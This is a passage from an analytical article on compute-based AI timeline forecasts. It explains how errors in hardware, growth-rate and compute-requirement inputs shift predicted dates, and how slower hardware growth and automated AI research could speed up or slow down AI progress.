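Alexander also uses METR's time horizons as evidence about the anchors. AI can already do tasks that take people hours, and AGI has not arrived, so Alexander rules out the version with a horizon of seconds. But METR measures the length of tasks a finished model can complete, while Cotra's horizon measures how long the model waits for feedback during training. As Karnofsky's essay example shows, a model trained with fast feedback might still do long tasks.

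The requirement has a large effect on the date. Davidson reran the 2023 model with a median requirement of about 10^31 FLOP, five orders of magnitude lower, without correcting the growth rates, and the median date moved from 2043 to 2033. In Crox's update, too, lowering the requirement moved the date more than correcting the growth rates did. The critic is right that growth rates alone don't explain the difference between 2050 and 2030. But the lower requirement is also a guess, so these results don't prove that Cotra's was wrong.

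Today's models provide only a loose check on these forecasts, because progress so far is consistent with either fast algorithmic improvement toward a high compute requirement or slower improvement toward a lower one. If algorithms have improved 3× a year since 2020, GPT-6 Astra's effective compute is about 7 × 10^29 FLOP, below the short-horizon anchor's 10^31. At 10× a year, it is about 9 × 10^32, more than Crox's requirement for automating all cognitive work. That comparison is rough because the 10× rate includes post-training. But AI can't yet do all cognitive work, so anyone who accepts that rate needs a higher requirement than Crox's.

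## How does a wrong belief about hardware change a predicted date?

The errors in Bio Anchors shifted its predicted date by very different amounts, because the effect of a mistake depends on where it enters the calculation. The basic formula finds the number of years remaining by dividing the logarithm of the gap (the compute requirement over present effective compute) by the logarithm of yearly growth in effective compute. The examples below are illustrations, not forecasts. Most of them use a gap of a million, roughly the distance from GPT-6 Astra's training compute to 10^33 FLOP. They also use the growth in effective compute that Alexander reports for recent years, 10.7× a year, of which 3.6× comes from training compute.

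### A wrong starting point

Suppose a forecaster believes the largest training run used 10^26 FLOP when it really used 10^27. The forecast then includes a tenfold increase that developers have already achieved. This makes the predicted date about one year too late if growth is 10.7× a year, and 1.8 years too late if it is 3.6× a year. Overestimating the compute requirement tenfold has the same effect. In both cases, the error is the same whether the target is near or far.

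Most disputes about present hardware therefore have little effect on the predicted date. Published estimates for recent closed models can disagree by a factor of four, which moves the date by 7 months at a growth rate of 10.7× a year and by 13 months at 3.6×. The compute requirement is a bigger problem because forecasters disagree about it by many orders of magnitude. An error of five orders of magnitude moves the date by 4.9 years at the faster rate and by 9 years at the slower one.

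A tenfold error in the estimated compute gap shifts the predicted date by a constant amount only while compute grows at a constant rate. If effective compute grows 10.7× a year for five years and then only doubles each year, developers close a 100,000-fold gap in 4.9 years, just before the slowdown, but take 7.8 years to close a million-fold gap. The tenfold error then moves the predicted date by three years instead of one.

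Forecasters are sometimes wrong about current hardware prices and spending. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) with 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", people with strong records at predicting world events. Hadshar reports in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* that some participants relied on old data about chip prices, and so unknowingly predicted that the lowest future price would be higher than the price at the time. The superforecasters also expected the most expensive training run of 2024 to cost $35 million. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had already spent about $50 million on GPT-4 by August 2022, though it hadn't yet released the model or disclosed its cost.

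At a growth rate of 10.7× a year, an error of a factor of 1.4 in present spending shifts the predicted date by less than two months. But the outdated belief distorted forecasts by more than that, because it also affected how much growth people expected. One team argued that training costs had been stuck at around $10 million for several years, which makes slow growth seem normal.

### A wrong growth rate

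An error in the growth rate shifts the predicted date more the further away that date is. The table shows this for a forecaster who assumes growth of 3.6× a year when the true rate is 10.7×.

| Gap | Years at 10.7× | Years at 3.6× | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One thousand | 2.9 | 5.4 | 2.5 years |
| One million | 5.8 | 10.8 | 5.0 years |
| One billion | 8.7 | 16.2 | 7.4 years |

The logarithm of 3.6 is 54% of the logarithm of 10.7, so the predicted wait is 1.85 times as long as it should be, however far away the milestone is. A forecaster who is slightly wrong about growth can still give a useful date for a milestone two or three years away, but the same mistake might ruin a forecast for the 2040s.

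Updating the forecast regularly exposes this kind of error. When the forecaster in the table measures effective compute again after a year, they will find it has grown as much as they had expected in 1.85 years, so the predicted date moves about ten months earlier. The same thing happens the next year. A date that keeps moving in one direction suggests a wrong growth rate, whereas correcting a wrong starting point moves the date only once.

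When Hadshar put the XPT superforecasters' answers into Cotra's model and left the compute requirement unchanged, the median date moved from 2050 to about 2090. The largest single cause was slower spending growth. The superforecasters' median answers implied that spending on the largest training run would double every 8.4 years, while Cotra had assumed 2.5 years. A hundredfold rise in spending takes 56 years at the first rate and 17 at the second. The superforecasters also expected the price of computation to halve every 4.1 years, compared with Cotra's 2.5.

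### The right rate for the wrong quantity

A forecaster can get the date wrong by using an accurate growth rate for the wrong quantity. Suppose a milestone needs a thousandfold increase in training compute, and algorithms don't improve. At 4× a year, roughly the recent growth of a leading developer's fleet, that takes 5.0 years. At 2.5× a year, the growth of chip sales, it takes 7.5 years. A forecaster who uses only the improvement in chip performance per dollar, 1.4× a year, gets 20.5 years.

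Hobbhahn made a subtler mistake of this kind. His 2022 revision of Cotra's model, *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, has the price of computation halving every 2.8 years, instead of Cotra's 2.5. This was his only disagreement with Cotra that moved the predicted date later. He has since written that he was probably wrong, because his data measured how fast chips do 32-bit arithmetic. AI developers mostly use numbers with fewer bits and circuits designed for them, and chips' speed at that work has improved faster.

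Another version of the error counts the same improvement twice. Steven Byrnes describes how this can happen in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). OpenAI spent about $43,000 to train GPT-2 in 2019. Seven years later, the researcher Andrej Karpathy's program nanochat could train a model of similar ability for $73. That is a 600-fold saving, or 2.5× a year. Byrnes guesses that it breaks down as follows:

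| Source of the saving | Factor |
|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6× |
| Better learning algorithms | 5× |
| Engineering for particular hardware | 2.5× |
| Better training data | 8× |

A forecaster might attribute the whole 600× saving to algorithmic progress and then multiply it by the growth in training compute. But cheaper hardware is one reason training compute has grown, so the forecast would count it twice. Without the hardware factor, the saving is 100-fold, or 1.9× a year. If training compute grows 3.6× a year, correcting the mistake lengthens the predicted time to close a millionfold gap from 6.3 years to 7.1.

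Engineering gains are also easy to count twice. Byrnes gives the example of a company that buys more chips, which then spend more time waiting for one another, so the share of their peak speed that is put to use falls from 60% to 40%. Its engineers then get the share back to 60%. Their work is valuable because it raises the chips' useful speed by a factor of 1.5, but an estimate of the training run's FLOP already includes that gain.

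Byrnes suspects that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, included gains like these in a 2025 guess that algorithms were improving about 4× a year. Byrnes has never trained a language model and is unsure what Amodei meant, so this charge of double counting is conjecture. Either way, the guess and the two estimates it seems to confirm, roughly 3× from Epoch AI and 3× from Gundlach and co-workers, don't all measure the same thing. The Gundlach estimate concerns the cost of running models, not training them, and Byrnes thinks it mostly reflects small models learning from larger ones.

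### Treating algorithms as independent of hardware

Suppose a forecaster expects training compute to grow 3.6× a year and algorithmic efficiency 3× a year. A millionfold gap would then take 5.8 years to close. If training compute really grows only 2.5× a year, the formula gives 6.9 years. This corrects only the hardware term and assumes that algorithmic efficiency still grows 3× a year, which may not be true.

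Algorithmic progress may also slow if compute growth slows, because the biggest past advances needed so much compute. Whitfill and colleagues build a link between compute and algorithms into their forecast. In the simplest version of such a link, the logarithm of algorithmic growth falls by the same proportion as the logarithm of compute growth. If compute growth falls from 3.6× to 2.5× a year, its logarithm falls by 28%, and algorithmic growth falls from 3× to 2.2× a year. Arrival then takes 8.1 years.

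| | Training compute | Algorithms | Years to close a millionfold gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original forecast | 3.6× | 3× | 5.8 |
| Slower compute, independent algorithms | 2.5× | 3× | 6.9 |
| Slower compute, algorithms half as responsive | 2.5× | 2.6× | 7.4 |
| Slower compute, algorithms slow in proportion | 2.5× | 2.2× | 8.1 |

With the full link, the hardware error delays arrival by 2.3 years, and a forecaster who ignored the link would estimate less than half that delay. The link also magnifies the error when compute grows faster than expected. If training compute grew 5× a year, arrival would take 5.1 years if algorithmic progress were independent of compute growth and 4.6 years if it sped up in proportion.

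### A wrong belief about the past

OpenAI's 2018 finding that compute in the largest training runs was growing about tenfold a year led many people to expect very capable AI sooner. In *Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"*, Garfinkel pointed out that the finding could also be a reason to expect it later. People already knew how much AI had improved, so if that improvement had taken more compute than they thought, each increase in compute had achieved less. They had also overestimated how long the growth in compute could last, since faster growth reaches physical and financial limits sooner.

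In a hypothetical example, an index of AI capability has risen 12 points a year and is now 60 points below a target. A forecaster thinks compute has been doubling every year, but it has been quadrupling.

| | What the forecaster believes | What is true |
|---|---|---|
| Past growth of compute | 2× a year | 4× a year |
| Points gained from ten times more compute | 40 | 20 |
| Extra compute needed to reach the target | 32-fold | 1,024-fold |
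| Years to the target if the trend continues | 5 | 5 |
| Years to the target if compute only doubles from now on | 5 | 10 |
| Years before compute reaches a 100-fold limit | 6.6 | 3.3 |

A forecaster who assumes half the actual growth in compute (on a logarithmic scale) and twice the actual return still predicts 12 points a year. While the trend continues, the predicted date is right, and comparing predicted with actual progress would not reveal the mistake. The mistake matters only when growth changes. If chipmakers announce that supply will double each year, the forecaster sees no change from the growth already assumed and still predicts five years, when the right answer is ten. If money or electricity limits developers to 100 times today's compute, the forecaster expects them to reach the target before the limit. Compute would actually reach the limit after 3.3 years, with progress still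 20 points short of the target.

Garfinkel considered the pessimistic reading the natural default because people react that way in other fields. For example, drug companies have spent exponentially more on research while the rate of new discoveries has stayed about the same, and nobody considers the rising budgets good news.

Garfinkel also described an exception. Faster growth does bring the predicted date forward if the compute needed for human-level AI has been estimated from evidence unrelated to past AI progress, such as the computation in a human brain. Revising the history of compute growth doesn't change that estimate. Garfinkel thought it very hard to make every step of this argument convincing. It requires estimating the threshold, showing that compute will reach it before growth runs out, and showing that compute is nearly all that is missing. Bio Anchors attempts this argument,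 so its users should expect AI sooner if they learn that growth is faster than they thought, whereas people who extrapolate from benchmark scores can't draw that conclusion.

Garfinkel also points out that OpenAI's data covered only the best-funded projects. If progress depends more on the compute available to a typical good researcher, we can infer little about future progress from the largest runs.

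Garfinkel expected progress to slow fairly soon unless something major changed. Compute growth did slow after 2017, but models kept improving, and several measures suggest they improved faster from 2024. He had adopted OpenAI's premise that compute was one of the main drivers of progress. The outcome casts more doubt on how much compute alone contributed to progress than on his reasoning about returns.

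### When something other than hardware becomes the limit

A forecast can have every hardware number right and still be wrong if hardware stops being what limits developers. On Cold Takes, Karnofsky described two ways this could happen, neither of which Bio Anchors models. Training data and practice environments for some crucial tasks might be extremely hard to obtain, which would delay transformative AI for a long time. Or a new kind of algorithm, perhaps inspired by neuroscience, could bring it sooner by making huge amounts of trial and error unnecessary.

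Data is easier to quantify. Under the Chinchilla rule, tokens should grow with the square root of compute, so a developer whose training compute quadruples each year must double its training text each year. Suppose there is 30 times as much usable text as the developer uses now, and the supply grows 20% a year once the developer has used it all. The target is a millionfold increase in training compute, which takes 10 years at 4× a year.

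The hardware forecast is exactly right for the first 4.9 years, so its track record gives the forecaster no warning of the slowdown that follows. By then compute has grown 900-fold and the text has run out. With text growing only 20% a year, the largest run that can use its compute well grows 1.44× a year, and the remaining factor of 1,100 takes another 19 years. The total is 24 years instead of 10. The delay would probably be shorter in practice, because developers can reuse text, write synthetic text or train a larger model than the rule recommends.

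Leaving out a new method usually does less harm to a forecast. The first reasoning models, for example, brought a one-time gain on hard questions worth ten times more compute. Omitting a gain of that size works like a wrong starting point and makes the predicted date one year too late if growth is 10.7× a year. The error is much larger if the method also changes how fast models improve afterwards.

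### Why fixed inputs make a forecast overconfident

Hobbhahn objected that Cotra's fixed growth rates made Bio Anchors too confident. He wanted chip prices and algorithmic efficiency to be distributions that change over time rather than "static singular values". His own version of the model still used single values, so he widened the result by hand. The model's best guess had a median of about 2036 and a 75th percentile of about 2052. His personal forecast had a median of 2041 and a 75th percentile of 2058.

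This example shows what a forecast leaves out when it assumes a fixed growth rate. Suppose a forecaster is 80% sure that the gap is between 10^4 and 10^8, with a median of 10^6. In one version of the forecast, effective compute grows exactly 10× a year. In the other, the forecaster is 80% sure that it grows between 5× and 20× a year. The gap and the uncertain growth rate each follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale.

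| | Growth fixed at 10× | Growth uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | 4.0 years | 3.7 years |
| Median | 6.0 years | 6.0 years |
| 90th percentile | 8.0 years | 9.5 years |
| Chance of arrival within 3 years | 3% | 4% |
| Chance of a wait longer than 10 years | 0.5% | 8% |

The extra uncertainty makes a long wait about fifteen times as likely but doesn't move the median, so anyone who looked only at the headline date would miss the change. The range of likely dates widens more on the late side than on the early side because the formula divides by the logarithm of the growth rate. Halving that logarithm adds six years to a six-year wait, while doubling it removes only three.

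When a forecast has more than two or three uncertain inputs, forecasters usually run simulations, as Davidson did. They can set each input in turn to several fixed values while the others vary, and see which input changes the date most. Alexander suggests on Astral Codex Ten that a formal analysis like this might have identified algorithmic progress as a crucial term in Bio Anchors.

Simulating a range of rates might have revealed that the assumed rate was wrong, but only if the range had been wide enough. Cotra estimated that the compute needed for a given result halves every 2 to 3.5 years, a gain of 1.2× to 1.4× a year. A simulation drawing from that range would have shown that the rate mattered, but it would never have produced the 3× a year that Alexander now uses.

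Simulations can also treat hardware growth as certain. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Project's model. Research speeds up as AI takes over a growing share of the tasks, and that share depends on effective compute. Most of the parameters have ranges, including the strength of diminishing returns in algorithmic efficiency and the share of research tasks that AI had automated in January 2026, which is set between 25% and 50%. But compute follows one fixed path, growing 2.6× a year until 2029, after which growth falls gradually from 2× to 1.25× a year by 2058.

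In METR's sensitivity analysis, the predicted date depended most on how quickly software research runs into diminishing returns and how much more capable AI has to become to automate the next share of tasks. The analysis did not vary the path of compute, so it doesn't show where hardware would rank. Thomas Kwa, who wrote the analysis, expects any reasonable model to predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it. In one of his examples of a stall, compute and staff grow more slowly from about 2030 and researchers find no new breakthroughs.

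Kwa's simulation draws each parameter independently. Suppose another model drew the growth of compute and the growth of algorithms this way, with equal uncertainty about each. If the two actually rise and fall together, the simulated range for their combined growth would be only about 70% as wide as it should be. Ignoring the link between hardware and algorithms can therefore make a forecast overconfident even when its central estimate is right.

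### How sensitive is Epoch AI's Direct Approach?

Outsiders have quite thoroughly tested one hardware-based model, Epoch AI's 2023 Direct Approach, which estimates the compute requirement from a scaling law. Epoch AI reasoned that an AI can probably do science if its scientific writing is indistinguishable from a human expert's. It therefore had to estimate how many tokens a judge would need to read to tell the two apart, and chose a range of 2,000 to 222,000, based on the length of a scientific paper.

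The scaling law converts this number into FLOP. On average, each token gives an ideal judge evidence equal to the model's loss above the floor, so halving that excess loss doubles the text needed. A second input, the slowdown factor, is how many times as much text a human judge needs as an ideal one. Its median is 53.

Hadshar replaced Epoch AI's growth assumptions with those of the XPT forecasters and left the compute requirement as it was.

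| | Epoch AI's defaults | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in spending | 34% to 91% | 6% to 11% | 6% to 20% |
| Yearly gain from algorithms | 1.6× to 4.5× | 1.2× to 1.6× | 1.4× to 1.7× |
| Present cost of the largest run | $60 million | $35 million | $60 million |
| Median date for transformative AI | 2036 | 2065 | 2052 |
| Chance by 2050 | 70% | 38% | 49% |

Growth in spending caused the largest part of the difference, closely followed by algorithmic progress. The present cost of training hardly mattered, as expected, since a factor of 1.7 in the starting point shifts the predicted date by only about five months even if effective compute grows just 3.6× a year. The superforecasters' range for spending growth doesn't overlap with Epoch AI's, so a simulation based on either range would have given the other side's view almost no probability.

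Epoch AI raised its own ranges for spending and algorithms in October 2023. After that and several other changes, the model's median is 2029.

But most of the disagreement was never about hardware. With the superforecasters' growth rates, the model gives a 53% chance of transformative AI by 2070. When the organizers asked the superforecasters directly, their median answer was 3.75%, as Hadshar reports. They evidently didn't believe that reaching the model's compute requirement would be enough. (The survey defined transformative AI as world output rising more than 15% above its previous peak within a year, which is a demanding test.)

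Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting* varied the requirement instead. The version its researchers used gave a median of 2033. When they assumed that an AI would have to fool a judge for ten times as long, about ten papers instead of one, the median moved to 2057. When they assumed that people are much better judges than Epoch AI had guessed, only two to five times slower than an ideal judge, it moved to 2076.

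A tenfold change in one input shifts the predicted date by 24 years here because it changes the compute required by far more than tenfold. A language model needs a tenth of the excess loss to make its text ten times as hard to tell apart from human writing. Under the scaling law that Epoch AI used, excess loss is inversely proportional to compute raised to the power 0.154, so cutting it to a tenth takes about 3 million times the compute. The forecast also caps spending, which slows the growth of compute, so each factor of ten eventually takes longer than the last.

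Changes in the opposite direction made little difference, and the researchers never got a median earlier than 2025. The model rules out the lowest compute requirements because training runs of about 10^25 FLOP haven't produced transformative AI. A sensitivity test can therefore look lopsided for reasons unrelated to how likely the early dates are.

### Errors that forecasters share

Agreement among several forecasts is a reason to trust them more only if their errors are independent. If five forecasts each have a typical error of four years, all from separate causes, their average has a typical error of only 1.8 years. If all five also share another error of four years, because they took growth rates from the same database, the typical error of the average rises to 4.4 years. Averaging a hundred such forecasts would only reduce it to 4.0. The shared error doesn't move the forecasts further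 apart, so comparing them wouldn't reveal it.

For example, many researchers used the Chinchilla formula's flawed published coefficients for two years before Besiroglu and colleagues corrected them. Convergence Analysis ran a notebook version of the Direct Approach with both sets of coefficients.

| | Original coefficients | Corrected coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| Median compute requirement | 10^36 FLOP | 10^34 FLOP |
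| Median date for transformative AI | 2054 | 2044 |
| Chance by 2030 | 10% | 19% |

A mistake in fitting one curve pushed the date back ten years. Anyone who relied on that curve for a long extrapolation would have erred in the same direction. The exact dates deserve little weight, because the notebook's original median of 2054 was 21 years later than the interactive model's 2033. The researchers suspect that the two versions used different values for the judge and the length of text.

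Forecasters also share inputs other than scaling laws. Davidson took over Cotra's compute requirement, and in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Karnofsky called Bio Anchors "the biggest non-trust-based input" to his view. Someone who treated all three as independent evidence for a date around the middle of the century would have counted Cotra's requirement three times. Today the common source is more often Epoch AI's data on compute and algorithms. Alexander and Crox both relied on it, and METR chose a compute path consistent with it up to 2029, then followed the AI Futures Project's path from 2030.

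Using the same data is often sensible, because few other groups collect it so carefully. A forecaster can test how much a forecast depends on it by rerunning the model with a different source, or with the shared number deliberately wrong. For example, a millionfold gap takes 5.8 years to close if algorithms improve 3× a year, but 8.0 years if they improve 1.57× a year, as Patel and Han measured in small models. If the lower figure is right, every forecast that uses the higher one is too early by a similar proportion.

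## What happens to AI timelines if hardware growth slows?

Estimates of how long a hardware slowdown would delay AI range from almost no time to many years. The disagreement is mostly about what limits algorithmic progress. If researchers are short of chips for experiments, slower hardware growth also slows algorithmic progress, and the delay is long. If they are short of time and ideas, AI could take over more of the research, and progress might stay fast even while the stock of chips grows slowly.

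### Why time horizons might grow in proportion to compute

Whitfill and colleagues assume that compute is the limit and work out what this means for METR's time horizon. Their model has two equations. One links the time horizon to effective compute:

Y = F(A × C)

Y is the 50% time horizon, A is algorithmic efficiency and C is training compute. F can be any smooth function. The other equation describes research:

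dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

The left side is the speed at which efficiency improves, and E is experimental compute. A larger λ means extra experiments help more. A larger β means the difficulty of finding new ideas rises faster as methods improve. The equation doesn't include the number of researchers.

Dividing both sides by A shows that the growth rate of efficiency is proportional to E^λ / A^β. More experiments raise this rate, while past progress lowers it. If efficiency grows too fast for the supply of experiments, A^β outpaces E^λ and growth slows down. If it grows too slowly, growth speeds up. The rate therefore settles at

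growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E

where growth is measured on a logarithmic scale. At the recent pace of compute growth, half of any deviation from this rate disappears within months.

The time horizon grows at γ × (growth of C + growth of A), where γ is the percentage rise in the horizon when effective compute rises by 1%. If training and experiments each keep a constant share of research compute, C and E grow at the same rate, and the result is

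growth of time horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of research compute

Whitfill and colleagues infer that γ is constant because time horizons and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. If γ is constant, time horizons grow in proportion to compute. If compute growth then falls from 4× to 2× a year, compute takes twice as long to grow by any given factor, so the time horizon takes twice as long to double.

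They estimate γ at about 0.454 and cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI. With those values, the time horizon grows 0.89 times as fast as compute on a logarithmic scale. The table applies this ratio to three rates of compute growth, counting a work week as 40 hours and a work year as 2,000 hours.

| Growth of research compute | Time horizon doubles every | Time to go from one-week to one-year tasks |
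|---|---|---|
| 4× a year, like OpenAI's fleet in 2025 | 6.8 months | 3.2 years |
| 2.5× a year, like recent chip sales | 10 months | 4.8 years |
| 1.6× a year, close to what SemiAnalysis's November forecast implies for 2027 to 2030 | 20 months | 9.4 years |

The top row is close to the seven-month doubling time that METR first measured.

### What the Llama and Qwen models can test

If γ is constant, the logarithm of the time horizon rises linearly with the logarithm of training compute, with the same slope whatever methods a developer uses. Whitfill and colleagues therefore looked for a shared slope in the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families.

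They had 30 data points. They inferred Qwen's time horizons from scores on other benchmarks and measured Llama's on METR's tasks, less carefully than METR usually does. They fitted one slope to all the data, with a separate starting level for each combination of model family and benchmark. The fit had an R² of 0.906, or 0.949 after the correction for Llama's training text.

A curve that bends downward fits slightly better still, with an R² of 0.972. On that curve, each increase in compute lengthens the time horizon by less than the one before.

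The test covers only half of the model. Comparing models trained with the same methods shows the effect of training compute when algorithms stay fixed, but not whether algorithms improve because of experimental compute. The Llama and Qwen results would look the same if algorithmic progress depended entirely on clever researchers.

### Delays under OpenAI's spending plan

To estimate the effect of a slowdown, Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's forecast of its compute spending through 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. They assumed that spending would then keep growing at the 2029–2030 rate, and that FLOP per dollar would improve as it had since 2018. Under these assumptions, OpenAI's compute grows at about its old rate until around 2028 and more slowly after that.

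The model predicts that AI will complete one-month tasks half the time in 2033, rather than in 2029, as it would if the old trend continued. For completing them 80% of the time, the predicted delay is seven years. This delay is longer because the tasks AI can complete 80% of the time are always shorter than those it can complete half the time, so more of the growth needed to reach one month has to happen after the slowdown.

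The delays get longer if returns to compute are diminishing. With the downward-bending line, AI becomes able to do one-week tasks at 50% reliability seven years late instead of two, because each task length takes more compute to reach and so more of the growth falls in the slow period.

### What has happened to time horizons since

Time horizons have grown much faster than the model would predict from OpenAI's compute. GPT-5 had a time horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes in August 2025. At one doubling every seven months, the horizon would have reached a 40-hour work week in early 2028, but GPT-6 Astra reportedly reached that length in September 2026.

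OpenAI's spending doesn't explain the difference. The company plans to triple its compute spending in 2026. With chips improving 1.3× to 1.5× a year per dollar, that would buy about four times as much computing power, similar to the previous year's growth. Under the formula, compute would have to grow almost 14× a year to produce the reported doubling every 3.6 months.

Some of the gap may come from measurement, since METR has changed its tasks, and its estimates for the best models have wide error ranges. Developers also put far more compute into reinforcement learning, which could have brought a large one-time gain. Algorithms may also have improved for reasons the research equation leaves out. In any of these cases, the multiplier of 0.89, which came from data up to 2025, is a poor guide to 2026. Slower compute growth could still slow the growth of time horizons, but from a faster starting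 pace.

The faster pace also makes the predicted delays less relevant. A horizon that doubles every 3.6 months would grow from a work week to a work month by about spring 2027, before the slowdown in OpenAI's plan begins. The slowdown would therefore mostly affect longer tasks and higher reliability, unless hardware growth slows sooner than OpenAI expected in 2025.

### The case for fast progress on fixed hardware

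Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that leaving researchers out of the research equation rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI improves itself faster and faster without more hardware. They also added human researchers to the equation, using an estimate that labor has twice the weight of experimental compute. Halving compute growth then slowed the growth of time horizons by about 45%, rather than the 50% found without researchers, if OpenAI's staff kept growing 1.6× a year.

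Adding labor has a small effect because companies can't hire very fast. If staff tripled every year, as some estimates for leading developers suggest, the same formula would give a slowdown of about 36% when compute growth falls from 4× to 2×. AI systems that do research could multiply far faster, because a developer can run more copies of a model on chips it already has.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* argues that soon after AI can fully automate AI research, developers will be able to run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. These automated researchers could improve network designs, training methods, data and the software around a model. Progress could be very rapid because none of this requires building a chip factory.

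Whitfill and colleagues accept that their forecast would no longer apply once such a process began. The dispute is therefore about whether a huge number of extra researchers could achieve much without a matching increase in experiments.

### How far can researchers replace experiments?

Suppose a developer has 100 researchers and enough chips to run 100 experiments a month. AI then does the work of 10,000 researchers, but the number of chips stays the same. If every idea needs one experiment of a fixed size, the developer still tests 100 ideas a month, and the extra labor adds nothing. But it would help a lot if the AI could design smaller experiments, spot bad ideas before testing them, or learn more from each result.

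Economists describe the possibilities with a formula for research effort R that combines labor L and experimental compute E:

R = (½L^ρ + ½E^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The number ρ measures how easily one input replaces the other. When ρ is very negative, the scarcer input limits research effort. As ρ approaches zero, the formula becomes √(L × E), a case known as Cobb-Douglas. When ρ is 1, researchers and experiments are interchangeable. The table shows how much research effort rises when labor grows and compute stays fixed, with the two inputs weighted equally.

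| How easily labor replaces compute | 10× labor | 100× labor | Unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 1× | 1× | 1× |
| With difficulty (ρ = −2) | 1.4× | 1.4× | 1.4× |
| Fairly well (ρ = −0.15) | 2.9× | 6.8× | About 100× |
| Cobb-Douglas (ρ = 0) | 3.2× | 10× | No limit |

AI Futures Project's median estimate for ρ is −0.15. At that value, a large AI workforce speeds up research several-fold even if the company gets no new chips. At −2, hiring every genius in the world would speed it up by only 40%. Nobody has measured ρ well. Cunningham and colleagues warn that the need for experiments might grow with the size of training runs, in which case estimates from small projects would understate the importance of compute at the frontier.

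### When would AI research sustain itself?

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham and colleagues ask under what conditions AI progress would keep accelerating even if the number of human researchers and the amount of compute stopped growing. They call this a self-sustaining acceleration.

Their central model is a loop. Better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI does more research, and more research produces better algorithms. The strength of the loop is the product of three elasticities, each of which is the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1% change in another:

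strength = (efficiency gained from research effort) × (research effort gained from capability) × (capability gained from efficiency)

If the strength of the feedback exceeds 1, each round of improvement leads to a larger one, and progress accelerates by itself. Below 1, each round is smaller than the last, and progress fades unless more people or chips keep coming in from outside.

Cunningham and colleagues put the return to research effort at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which rises by about 6.5 points when effective compute is multiplied by e (about 2.7). For the loop's strength to exceed 1, each extra point must therefore raise research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

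They estimate that each point has recently raised engineers' productivity by about 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, studies had not shown that AI made engineers faster. In a later survey, Anthropic's engineers thought Claude made them about four times as productive. If productivity quadruples over 16 points, each point adds about 9%, since 1.09^16 is about 4.

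The 9% is probably too high as an average for the period. It relies on engineers' opinions of their own productivity, and coding faster doesn't speed up research by the same amount if experiments take just as long. The survey was also about Claude Mythos Preview, a different model from the one whose score went into the estimate. But the average could hide a recent rise, because AI contributes much more to research now than it did in early 2025. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is probably not yet self-sustaining, though it is getting stronger.

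Even with a loop below the threshold, AI research would magnify whatever growth comes from people and chips, but a hardware slowdown would still slow progress. At 9% a point, the loop's strength is about 0.6, so a 1% improvement in efficiency leads to another 0.6%, then 0.36%, and so on, for a total of about 2.5%.

Even a self-sustaining acceleration might be brief. Suppose training has two stages that each use half of the compute, and AI researchers can improve only one of them. Making that stage infinitely efficient would only double overall efficiency. AI might also get much better at work that computers can check, such as tuning algorithms, while improving slowly at messier work. A forecaster who watched only research benchmarks would then expect transformative AI too early.

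The paper adds a slower feedback loop through investment, much as in Davidson's 2023 model, so hardware growth depends partly on AI progress. Investors may buy fewer chips if AI stops improving, or pay for a new expansion if it becomes far more useful.

### How the AI Futures Model combines the two effects

The AI Futures Model, which AI Futures Project released in December 2025, includes both slowing compute growth and automated research. It uses the same kind of research equation as Whitfill and colleagues but replaces experimental compute with a broader measure of research effort. Coding labor and experimental compute together determine how many experiments a developer can run. The model multiplies that number by "research taste", the skill of choosing good experiments and learning from them.

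As AI improves, it first takes over more of the coding. Automating more coding helps less and less, because the developer runs short of compute for experiments. Better research taste doesn't have this problem, since it makes each experiment more valuable. In 38% of simulations using the settings of Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, improvements in taste alone are enough to make progress accelerate after AI has automated all the research. With his median settings, they are not enough, and each doubling of research speed would take 20% longer than the one before if nothing else improved.

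The model's predecessor shows how much such assumptions can move a date. AI Futures Project had built it for *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025. With median settings, the old model predicted a "superhuman coder" in January 2027, while the new one predicts it in December 2031. AI Futures Project attributes the five-year difference to these changes:

| Change | Approximate effect |
|---|---|
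| Smaller speed-up from AI before it can do all coding | 2 years later |
| Slower growth of compute and staff | 1 year later |
| Counting experimental compute as well as labor | 1 year later |
| Other revised settings | 1 year later |

The second row also includes slower hiring, so assumptions about compute account for somewhat less than two of the five years. Much of the two-year change in the top row came from correcting mistakes. The old model left out diminishing returns to software research, and a bug inflated its estimate of how much early AI systems would help.

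### What the sensitivity analyses find

Slower hardware growth moves the forecast date much less than changing the assumption about whether each doubling of the time horizon takes less effective compute than the last, which has little to do with hardware. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) notes that changing this assumption can shift the arrival of an Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. The current doubling time and the horizon required for full coding automation also strongly affect the date. A shortage of experimental compute matters more in the later stage, when AI has automated coding but is not yet superintelligent.

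Thomas Kwa built METR's simpler model partly to avoid relying on time horizons. It assumes that some research tasks always need people. If AI does a fraction f of the tasks almost instantly, the same amount of human labor completes 1/(1 − f) times as much research, or 100 times as much at 99% automation. The median simulation reaches 99% automation in 2032, even though compute growth slows at the end of the decade.

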